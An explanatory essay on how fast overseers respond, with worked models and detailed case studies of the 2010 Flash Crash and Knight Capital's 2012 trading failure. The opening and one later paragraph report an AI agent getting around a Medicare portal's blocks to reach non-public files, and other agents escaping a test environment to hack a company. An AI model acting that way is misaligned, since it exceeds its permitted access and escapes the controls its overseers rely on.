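# When Actors Move Faster Than Their Overseers: Markets, Bank Runs, Cyber Intrusions and AI Agents

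## Why an overseer's response time matters

An overseer has some power to stop, undo or punish what an actor does. Courts, financial regulators, stock exchanges, nuclear inspectors and a company's own security staff all have such powers. Many of them rely on after-the-fact review, meaning an inquiry, cancellation, lawsuit or penalty that begins once the act is complete. This works tolerably when overseer and actor are both people, but less well when the actor is a program. In high-frequency trading, programs place and withdraw orders within fractions of a second. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions of its own with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. It can finish the task before any official knows that it began.

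On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September, 84 days later, in an email to a public mailbox. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the agency took another five days to tell the government's cyber security centre, and the Prime Minister's office heard of it only the weekend after that. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, so the damage may well be small,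 but nobody in Canberra could have limited it before September if it had been large.

### The parts of a response

Response time here means the time from the start of a harmful act to the moment something stops it. It has three parts: detection, which lasts until a person or a monitoring system notices the act; decision, which lasts until somebody settles what to do; and action, which lasts until the chosen measure takes effect. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used a similar division for computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. It added up the time needed to detect the worm, inform every participant in the defence, and activate the defence. The total included no time for deliberation, and the paper concluded that a workable defence would have to react automatically.

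Nuclear safety has stricter time limits. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), measures time from the moment the plant needs protection. The operator then has to notice the alarm, diagnose the fault, plan a response and carry it out before it is too late for the safety system to bring the plant to a safe state. If the analysis shows the operator finishing after that point, the safety case fails. ONR ordinarily doesn't let designers rely on human action in roughly the first 30 minutes after the alarm, and it expects the safety system to start automatically for any fault that needs a faster response.

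The 30-minute rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and understand little. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from measurements of operators. *Item B-17*, a 1982 analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put rough numbers on the same concern. It assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. These were working assumptions, and the NRC called the uncertainties very large.

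ONR accepts quicker human responses in some jobs. A crane driver, for example, is already at the controls and faces few possible faults. The right response to all of them is to stop the crane, so the driver needs almost no time to decide.

Response time ends when the harm stops, while time to adjudication lasts until an authority has ruled on the act, which usually takes far longer. *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (ThinkAdvisor, 2019) reports that in fiscal 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, took an average of 25 months from opening a matter to starting an enforcement action, against a target of 20. The SEC's inspector general later tested the data behind the agency's timeliness goals and had no concerns about their completeness or accuracy. The 25 months don't include the time it then takes to decide the case.

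A third interval is the reporting deadline, which is the time the law allows between a triggering event, such as a reasonable belief that an intrusion occurred, and notice to an authority. The deadline limits how long the authority can remain unaware of the event, but it does not by itself stop the activity being reported.

### What delay costs

Some harms accrue at a constant pace. A broken trading program, like the one that ran at the brokerage Knight Capital for 45 minutes in 2012, can do harm of roughly this sort. Then

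loss = rate × response time

and an overseer who takes twice as long lets through twice the loss.

Other harms feed on themselves, as when each copy of a worm makes further copies. If the harm starts at H₀ and doubles every τ (the doubling time), then

loss after time t = H₀ × 2^(t/τ)

An invented example shows how far apart the two formulas run.

| Time until the stop | Steady harm of 1 unit a minute | Harm that starts at 1 unit and doubles each minute |
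|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 32 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 minutes | 15 | 32,768 |

When harm doubles every minute, stopping it one minute sooner halves the total, whether the overseer saves that minute in detection, decision or action. The absolute reduction is largest for slow overseers. Stopping at nine minutes instead of ten prevents 512 units of harm, while stopping at four instead of five prevents only 16.

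The formula also implies that an overseer who can tolerate a loss of L has τ × log₂(L/H₀) to respond. In the example, that is about 6.6 minutes for a loss of 100 times H₀, and one minute more for a loss of 200 times H₀. Tolerating more damage therefore adds very little time. If the actor speeds up and τ halves, the time available halves too.

No harm keeps doubling forever. Moore and colleagues use a standard epidemic model in which the infected share i of the vulnerable machines grows at the rate β × i × (1 − i), where β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. Growth is exponential while i is small, slows as uninfected machines run out, and then stops. After that point, further delay by an overseer does not increase the number of infected machines.

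In the same model, an outbreak dies out if the defence reacts faster than a certain threshold. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm based on Code-Red, which spread in 2001. Each infected machine tries ten random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 are vulnerable, so it finds a victim about once every 20 minutes. They found that a defence that blocks infected machines one at a time must react within those 20 minutes to cut them off before they spread the worm. If it takes two hours, the worm infects every vulnerable machine within a day. A defence that recognises the worm's code can take nearly two hours and still work, because a single alert blocks every copy. These figures are all best cases, because the simulation assumed that every machine on the Internet takes part in the defence and receives each alert at the same instant.

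### Where oversight can act

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), Steven Shavell classified methods of enforcement partly by their timing. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), he distinguished intervention before an act, after the act whether or not harm follows, and after harm. His model has no stage during the act because the party commits only a single act, such as firing a gun. He notes that a fuller model would allow for several acts in a row, so that police who saw someone draw a gun might prevent the shot. Trading programs and AI agents act thousands of times in a row, so intervention during the sequence matters a great deal. For them, it makes sense to distinguish four points for intervention: before the act, automatically during it, by human decision during it, and afterwards.

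Before the act, an overseer can refuse a licence, cap what an actor may do, or require a pre-trade control, an automatic check that blocks an order from reaching the market if it breaks a set limit. When this works, no harm begins, so response time doesn't matter. The difficulty is knowing in advance which acts are dangerous. Shavell argues that the less the state knows about the danger of an act, compared with the person who commits it, the stronger the case for waiting, since harm is itself evidence of danger. Prevention can also be far too expensive; his example is putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving. With AI agents, testers can't fully know what an agent will do. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, developers build agents to work flexibly across tasks without step-by-step instructions, so no tester can list every sequence of actions in advance.

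Automatic intervention during an act depends on a pre-commitment rule, which is set before an event and determines the response, so that nobody has to decide at the time. A circuit breaker is a pre-commitment rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Response time then includes only the time needed to detect the problem and act. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose a similar mechanism for companies that use AI, but have not tested it. Their gateway would permit, alter, block or hold each action, with a target time of under a tenth of a second. Automatic rules can make mistakes because nobody judges each case before they take effect. For example, Moore and colleagues note that a false alarm in their worm defence would cut off healthy machines.

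A kill switch, by contrast, lets a person or authority shut a system down at once, but it does nothing until somebody decides to use it. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security products, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first point of entry to other systems, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite the 27-second figure to argue that a process in which a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and act cannot intervene. They are surely right about that intrusion. The average leaves more time, but even 29 minutes is within the period in which ONR would prefer not to depend on a human at all.

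An overseer can also make the actor wait. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends confirmation prompts before high-impact steps, and software that holds a doubtful step while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on it. The actor's speed then doesn't matter for that step, because it can't happen without approval. But approval requests pile up, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the resulting "oversight saturation", in which agents produce work faster than reviewers can examine it and tired reviewers approve by reflex. The problem can persist for a long time before anything visibly breaks.

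### What review afterwards can still do

An overseer who reviews an act after it is complete can reverse it, compensate the victims, deter the next actor, or teach people how to prevent a repeat, but delay hinders some of these more than others.

A slow response hampers reversal most, because reversal works only if things are still roughly as the act left them. Stock exchanges can cancel a clearly erroneous execution, a completed trade so far from the prevailing price that their rules allow cancellation. The longer an exchange takes to do so, the more people will have made further trades in reliance on the first one. Some acts cannot be undone however quickly the overseer responds. For example, a court cannot make a stranger forget a file they have read. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that rollbacks may not always work as a safeguard, since an agent's actions may be irreversible.

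A victim who is paid two years late, with interest, has lost less than one whose stolen data spread around the world in the meantime. Compensation falls short when the damage exceeds what the responsible firm can pay. Suppose the firm behind the doubling harm in the table has assets of 100 units. If someone stops the harm at five minutes, the firm can pay for all 32 units of damage. At ten minutes, it can pay for less than a tenth of the damage. The victims lose most of their compensation in those five minutes, and a faster court could not recover it.

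Deterrence, when it works, influences an actor before the act because the actor expects a penalty. According to Shavell, its strength depends on how likely the penalty is and how large it can be. A slow court need not reduce either, but delay reduces them indirectly when logs are lost or the company dissolves before judgment.

Lessons from one incident lose much of their value if they arrive after the next. For 84 days, Services Australia could not repair a weakness that it did not know it had. During that time, OpenAI disclosed that some of its other agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. It is unclear what an earlier inquiry in Canberra would have taught, but the one that opened in September was too late to help in July.

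### Too fast to stop, or too slow to decide

Harm may be complete before the authorities respond because the act was too fast for any possible response, or because nobody made a decision while there was still time. These two failures look alike in hindsight.

ONR's timetable suggests a way to tell failures of speed from failures of decision, which is to compare the last moment at which a stop would have helped with the earliest moment at which an alert overseer with full authority could have stopped the act. If the earliest possible stop comes too late, more diligence on the day would not have helped, and the remedy is limits and circuit breakers installed beforehand. If it comes in time, the failure was one of decision, and faster machinery may not help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names four conditions for real control, only one of which is time: the reviewer must have good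 enough evidence to judge from, long enough to weigh it, the power to step in, and a way to change the outcome. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a survey in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI to a single role, and they add that the person in that role often cannot halt a deployment. An earlier alarm would be of little use to someone without that power.

The Medicare breach probably involved both failures. Investigators will have to determine whether anyone could have cut the agent off while it was in the portal. But machine speed does not explain the five days between OpenAI's email and the report to the cyber security centre, or most of the 84 days before it. Even when an act takes seconds, people have usually had much longer to set limits beforehand, while writing the program and connecting it to the outside world.

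Rules fixed in advance can help when an overseer is indecisive, as well as when the actors it oversees move too fast. In the opinion piece *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) wants Congress to give an AI regulator firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. The agency could still be slow, but its delay would no longer leave the industry without a rule.

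## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash was a sudden fall and recovery in US share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped more than 600 points in five minutes, according to Dechert (2020), a law firm that later defended a trader in connection with the crash. The index was briefly down about 1,000 points, which Reuters (2020) equated with nearly $1 trillion of market value. Most prices recovered within half an hour. A five-second automatic pause had interrupted the fall in the futures market before any official could have made a decision. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation, and the only well-known arrest came almost five years after the crash.

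### How an electronic market works

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order states the worst price a trader will take and waits in the book until somebody accepts it. A market order takes the best price available, whatever that is. When few buyers are waiting, even a modest sale uses up the highest offers to buy and moves the price down.

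Stop orders can make this much worse. A stop order to sell takes effect only when the price falls to a chosen level. Investors use these orders to limit their losses, but each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order.

Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same instant, so market makers trade with each as they come. They offer to buy and sell all day, hold contracts briefly, and earn the difference between their buying and selling prices. They limit how many contracts they hold at once.

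An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, settled in cash on a fixed date. The E-mini, the future at the centre of the crash, follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At the time, one contract was worth a little over $50,000. The E-mini trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where nobody has a formal duty to act as market maker. Arbitrageurs keep its price close to that of the underlying shares by buying in whichever market is cheaper and selling in the other.

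### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees securities. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's narrative at length.

Prices had been falling all day on bad news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge the shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the group as Waddell & Reed. The group used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavier trading therefore made the program sell faster, even when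 collapsing prices were the cause.

High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and some longer-term investors bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought futures and sold shares against them, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's order book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

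Donohue (2010), then chief executive of CME Group, which owns the exchange, reconstructed the final second before trading paused in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*. At 2:45:27 the E-mini stood just under 1,070 points. Several sellers pushed the price down to 1,062, where a stop order for 150 contracts became active and took it to 1,060.25. That set off more stop orders, which traded down to 1,059, where another 150-contract stop took the price to 1,056. The price fell 12.75 points in the last half-second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts, and the last six points took five milliseconds. More stop orders would have become active at 1,056, but at 2:45:28 the exchange's software suspended trading for five seconds.

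The futures began to recover when trading resumed, but many individual shares kept falling. Accenture, a consulting company that had traded near $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000 each. These prices came from stub quotes, placeholder offers that market makers post far from the real price and never expect anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 values. Exchanges cancelled such trades that evening. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

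### Five seconds without trading

CME's Stop Logic, the software feature that stopped the E-mini, is a circuit breaker aimed at chains of stop orders. It pauses trading when such orders would move the E-mini by more than six points, roughly half a percent. Traders can still enter, change or cancel limit orders during the pause. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning. The market-wide circuit breakers never took effect. Donohue explained that the Dow fell by just under 10%, at a time of day when the trigger was a 20% decline.

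The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to work out what was going on, but it was ten times as long as the half-second in which 1,100 contracts had just changed hands. At that pace, the remaining buy orders would have run out in about another half-second. The pause gave new buyers time to arrive, because trading programs can place orders in far less than five seconds. The auction probably helped too, since a buyer could bid without the risk that a faster seller would accept the bid just before the price fell again.

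It is harder to establish whether the pause caused the rebound, but the timing fits. SEC (2010) staff slides presented that May date the start of the rebound to the pause, and Donohue's figures show the E-mini reopening at 1,056.75 and reaching 1,097 within three minutes. The recovery also did not depend on the large seller finishing, since CME Group (2010) reported that the fund made more than half of its sales while prices were rising.

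Donohue also compared the futures with individual shares, which had no equivalent of Stop Logic and kept falling for minutes. But the New York Stock Exchange did slow trading in some of them. When it slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, orders went to other venues that had fewer buyers and no similar rule, and the shares reached their low of $39.37 at 2:47:15. Traders could not avoid the E-mini's pause this way because the contract traded nowhere else. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a halt must cover every venue than that five seconds is long enough.

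Aldrich and colleagues offer another possible explanation, based on delays in trade data. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini, began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, so traders were seeing increasingly stale prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have withdrawn when they could no longer trust the data and returned once they could see from the labels that the reports were late. The labelling began shortly after CME's pause, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

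The pause interrupted the chain of stop orders, because no trades could take place during it. It plausibly also produced a 40-point rally, but this is unproven. SPY turned at almost the same moment without a pause of its own. Arbitrage with the futures would explain this, but so would another cause that affected both markets. CME, which designed the pause, is its most confident advocate.

### What the high-frequency traders did

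Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data. They used CME's records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, which identify the accounts on both sides and flag which order was already waiting and which one traded against it. The records cover more than 15,000 accounts.

Nobody in this market registers as a high-frequency trader, so the researchers classified accounts by how they had traded on the three days before the crash. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days. Its position at the close had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day could differ from that closing level by only about 0.5% of volume. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". They kept these labels for 6 May, so an account's behaviour in the crash could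 not affect its classification.

They then measured how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σβᵢ(Δpₜ₋ᵢ / 0.25) + εₜ, for i = 0 to 20

yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds at second t, and Δyₜ is the change in that number. Δp is the change in price, and dividing it by 0.25 converts it to ticks, the smallest steps the price can take. Each β measures how strongly the group's buying or selling went with price changes in the same second or one of the 20 before it. The remaining terms account for the group's earlier trades and holdings, and ε is the part the equation doesn't explain. The researchers then tested whether these relationships changed during the fall or the recovery.

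There was little evidence that the high-frequency traders' pattern changed during the fall, since only one of the price relationships differed significantly. The market makers' pattern did change, in a way that fits the theory that ordinary intermediaries pull back when holding contracts becomes too risky.

But high-frequency traders did not normally calm the market. They tended to buy in the same seconds as prices rose and sell as prices fell, while market makers did the opposite. On the three earlier days, they made about 34% of the sales that accepted a waiting buy order. Their share was about 55% for the last 100 contracts traded before the price dropped a step. Kirilenko and colleagues read this as a sign that fast traders were accepting orders that slower traders had not had time to withdraw. The pattern on 6 May was similar.

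These traders also could not have absorbed the fund's sale, because they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further as they sold.

The paper's claims became more cautious over time. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) wrote that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders had "contributed to it". In the abstract of the final version, which the journal accepted in 2016, they claim only that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. That is about as much as the regression can support. The regression can't separate cause from effect because prices and holdings influence each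 other, and a failure to detect a change doesn't prove that none occurred. The data also leave out orders that never traded, so they can't show buyers withdrawing their offers.

### Disputes over the cause

CME Group responded to the joint report the day it was released. It said the fund's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of volume while the fund was selling. During the three and a half minutes when the market fell most steeply, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales. CME Group considered the order a legitimate hedge that was carried out sensibly.

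These percentages are a poor measure of pressure on the price. Much of the volume came from intermediaries buying contracts and quickly reselling them, which adds to volume without taking contracts off the market. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that, between 2:32 and the pause, investors reducing their exposure sold 33,944 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts over nearly the same period. Other investors were selling too, but the fund's sales alone were about as large as the imbalance.

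Nanex, a market data company, also disputed the official account, arguing that the fund never submitted orders that would trade at once and only waited for buyers to come to it. Menkveld and Yueshen had the fund's own trading data and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which seems to refute that argument. In *The Flash Crash*, they blame a breakdown in arbitrage between markets, which left the fund dependent on the buyers in a single venue. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they add that the shares whose prices first diverged across venues were also the first to crash. Their evidence, which they describe as suggestive, helps to explain why the sale did so much damage, but it doesn't clear the fund of responsibility.

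In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton read the joint report as showing that "there was no one culprit", only a large automated sale in an already nervous market. Kirilenko and colleagues' work is not independent confirmation of the report, because they did it while working for the CFTC and the report drew on an early version. Aldrich and colleagues provide a better check. They examined the E-mini's full order book, including orders that never traded, and found it consistent with the regulators' account.

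### Nearly ten years of review

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. They alleged that his large sell orders had contributed to the crash by making it look as though many more sellers were waiting.

Aldrich and colleagues doubted that Sarao's alleged spoofing caused the crash. They found a large surplus of sell orders in the hour before it, as such spoofing would produce. But those orders sat well away from the current price, and surpluses at that distance had almost no relationship with later price movements. The researchers couldn't rule out that some programs watched such orders and reacted to them, but argued that even then Sarao could not have foreseen a crash. Experts for the government had concluded that such orders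 do affect prices.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, but his plea did not settle what caused the crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he had faced 22 counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. The judge sentenced him in January 2020 to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention, after he had helped the government identify other offenders.

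| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | Preliminary staff report | 12 days |
| 30 September 2010 | Joint report, released the next day | Almost 5 months |
| 18 February 2011 | Advisory committee's recommendations | 9 months |
| April 2015 | Sarao's arrest | Almost 5 years |
| 28 January 2020 | Sarao's sentence | 9 years and 8 months |

The SEC approved automatic halts for individual shares on 10 June 2010, before the last of the three official documents on the crash was published. Its Market Access Rule later required brokers to use pre-trade controls. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page lists the dates of the three documents.

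The reconstruction was slow partly because there was so much material. For a single hour of trading in a single contract, CME had to consider more than three million system messages and 8,300 active accounts. Its staff looked closely at the most significant participants and, by late June 2010, had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. Spoofing is hard to find in such records because the orders that reveal it never trade, and an investigator also has to show that the trader meant to cancel them.

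Shares were harder still to trace, because they traded on many venues that each kept their own records. Investigators had to collect and match those records to follow one customer's orders. Some of what they needed was not in any record. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts could not see the instructions inside the trading programs, or rerun the afternoon without one of the suspected causes.

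Because trading records were scattered, the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. This database is meant to track every order for US-listed shares and share options, across all venues, from placement to execution or cancellation. Its cost has been contentious, and brokers have gone to court over their share. The database makes after-the-fact review faster but can't halt a trade. It also leaves out futures, so it would have helped investigators trace the one-cent trades in Accenture, but not the fund's E-mini sales or Sarao's spoofing.

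## Knight Capital's 45 minutes on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, while processing 212 small customer orders, one of its programs sent millions of orders into the market. Knight took 45 minutes to stop the program and lost more than $460 million. The fault lay inside a single company, unlike the Flash Crash, in which many firms' programs reacted to one another. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the agency's case, traces the failure back nine years. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

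### A disused function and a missed server

The program was an order router called SMARS. It took a customer's order, known as the parent, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues to fill it. An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If switched on after that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders no matter how many shares had already been traded.

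In 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace an old function, Power Peg, but it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July a technician installed the code in stages on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag therefore activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

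### From the first email to the failed repair

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending staff automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The firm thus had about 89 minutes, roughly twice the length of the failure itself, to find the fault before it lost any money.

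When trading began, the eighth server sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. Over 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The SEC reported 4 million executions in its enforcement order, or about 1,500 a second, but more than 4 million orders sent in its press release (SEC, 2013). Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. It was also short by about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

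Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The positions appeared in an account that collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly identify their source. Their monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no alarms, did not display the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This let further customer orders with the flag set off the old Power Peg code on those servers too, though undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step when software fails.

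This was mainly a failure to decide. People saw the problem at the start and could have disconnected the router before they understood it, but they hesitated, and the router sent orders so fast that the delay was very expensive. The SEC said the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### What a five-minute limit would have saved

A loss of $460 million spread evenly over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a firm-wide limit that stopped the router after five minutes would have held Knight's loss to about $51 million, saving $409 million.

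The loss almost certainly did not build up evenly. Knight's own orders moved prices against it, and it then had to get rid of the positions because most of the trades stood. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume. Large positions usually cost more per share to unwind than small ones. If Knight's positions grew steadily and the cost per share rose in proportion to their size, the loss would grow with the square of time:

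loss after 5 minutes = $460 million × (5/45)² ≈ $6 million

The limit would then have saved about $454 million. The failed repair also suggests that the later minutes cost more than the early ones. But Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened, so the router may have sent the most orders at the start, and the first five minutes could have cost more than $51 million. The SEC's order contains no minute-by-minute figures to settle this.

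A limit in dollars would have been more practical than one in minutes, because a program can't detect when a fault began. Knight's long and short positions together grew by an average of $148 million a minute, or about $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected, but nothing enforced it. At the average rate, the faulty trades would have exceeded that limit in less than a second. Stopping the whole firm at $2 million might have caused many false alarms, but even a $1 billion limit would have halted the router after about seven minutes. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

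### The rule that Knight was already under

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applied it to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers use their access. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, although the SEC postponed some requirements until November 2011. The whole rule was in force when Knight's router failed.

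The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker's pre-trade controls to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, either singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and cannot leave them to the customer.

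| Requirement | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would breach a firm-wide capital limit | No firm-wide limit connected to the systems that sent orders |
| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | Checks earlier in the process, but none that compared what left the router with what had entered it |
| Have procedures for managing the risks of market access | No written procedure for installing router code, and none to guide staff in an incident |
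| Keep a written description of the controls | A document that was still incomplete, and partly wrong, in mid-2012 |
| Review the controls every year | Reviews that did not consider whether the router might malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate that "processes" existed, which the SEC accepted was a drafting mistake |

Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

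The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how high a limit should be. It requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, which leaves the most important choice to each broker. This is hard to avoid, because a sensible limit for a large bank would be too high to protect a small broker. But a firm can therefore have every required kind of control and still let a disastrous order through.

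### A penalty worth 70 seconds of trading

On 16 October 2013, more than 14 months after the failure, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, lists earlier cases under the rule that Nasdaq and the Chicago Board Options Exchange had brought against other brokers.

The penalty was 2.6% of the loss, or about what Knight had lost every 70 seconds, assuming a steady rate. A press report that the campaign group Better Markets quoted in *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014) said that the incident nearly destroyed Knight and led to its takeover by a rival, Getco. The two companies had combined on 1 July 2013, so Knight was already a subsidiary of the merged group when the SEC penalised it.

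The $12 million penalty probably added little deterrence, since a missing control could already cost its owner 38 times as much. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the failure but did not foresee it. The penalty also did not compensate the investors who had traded at worse prices because of Knight's orders, since the money went to the US Treasury.

The case was more useful as instruction. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released software, controlled its routers and responded to incidents, and it had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agreed alternatives. WilmerHale pointed out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so the order helped show other brokers what the agency expected. The order came more than two years after brokers first had to comply with the rule.

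### Kill switches and Regulation SCI

After trading in Nasdaq-listed shares was interrupted on 22 August 2013, SEC chair Mary Jo White called the heads of the exchanges to a meeting (SEC, 2013). She asked for kill switches that would let exchanges shut down trading when technology failed, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Calls for Kill Switches Post-Nasdaq Outage*. Nasdaq filed its plan for a kill switch in February 2014. Compliance Week reported that NYSE's parent company intended to do the same and that BATS, another exchange operator, already had a kill switch.

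Nasdaq's version was a circuit breaker for a single firm, because it needed no decision once the limits were set. Limits could differ between trading desks, and the firm received an automatic email as it approached one. According to Compliance Week, if the firm exceeded a limit, the exchange cancelled all its open orders, and the firm had to explain what had happened and how it had fixed the problem before it could trade again. The SEC (2015) approved a tool for Nasdaq's options market that was closer to a true kill switch, since it let firms withdraw their own quotes and orders.

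An exchange's switch doesn't depend on the broker's own software, so it can still work when that software fails. But both of Nasdaq's tools were optional, so they protected only firms that chose to use them. An exchange that counts only the orders it receives also can't see a firm's total position. Knight's router sent orders to several venues, so a limit at one would not have stopped trading at the rest.

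The SEC's other response was Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, which it proposed in March 2013, seven months after Knight's failure, and adopted in November 2014. It requires exchanges, some alternative trading venues and certain clearing agencies to keep their systems reliable and secure, and to monitor them for faults. Being a broker would not have been enough to bring Knight under the rule. In 2023 the SEC proposed to cover more firms, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, as LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025) and Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* record.

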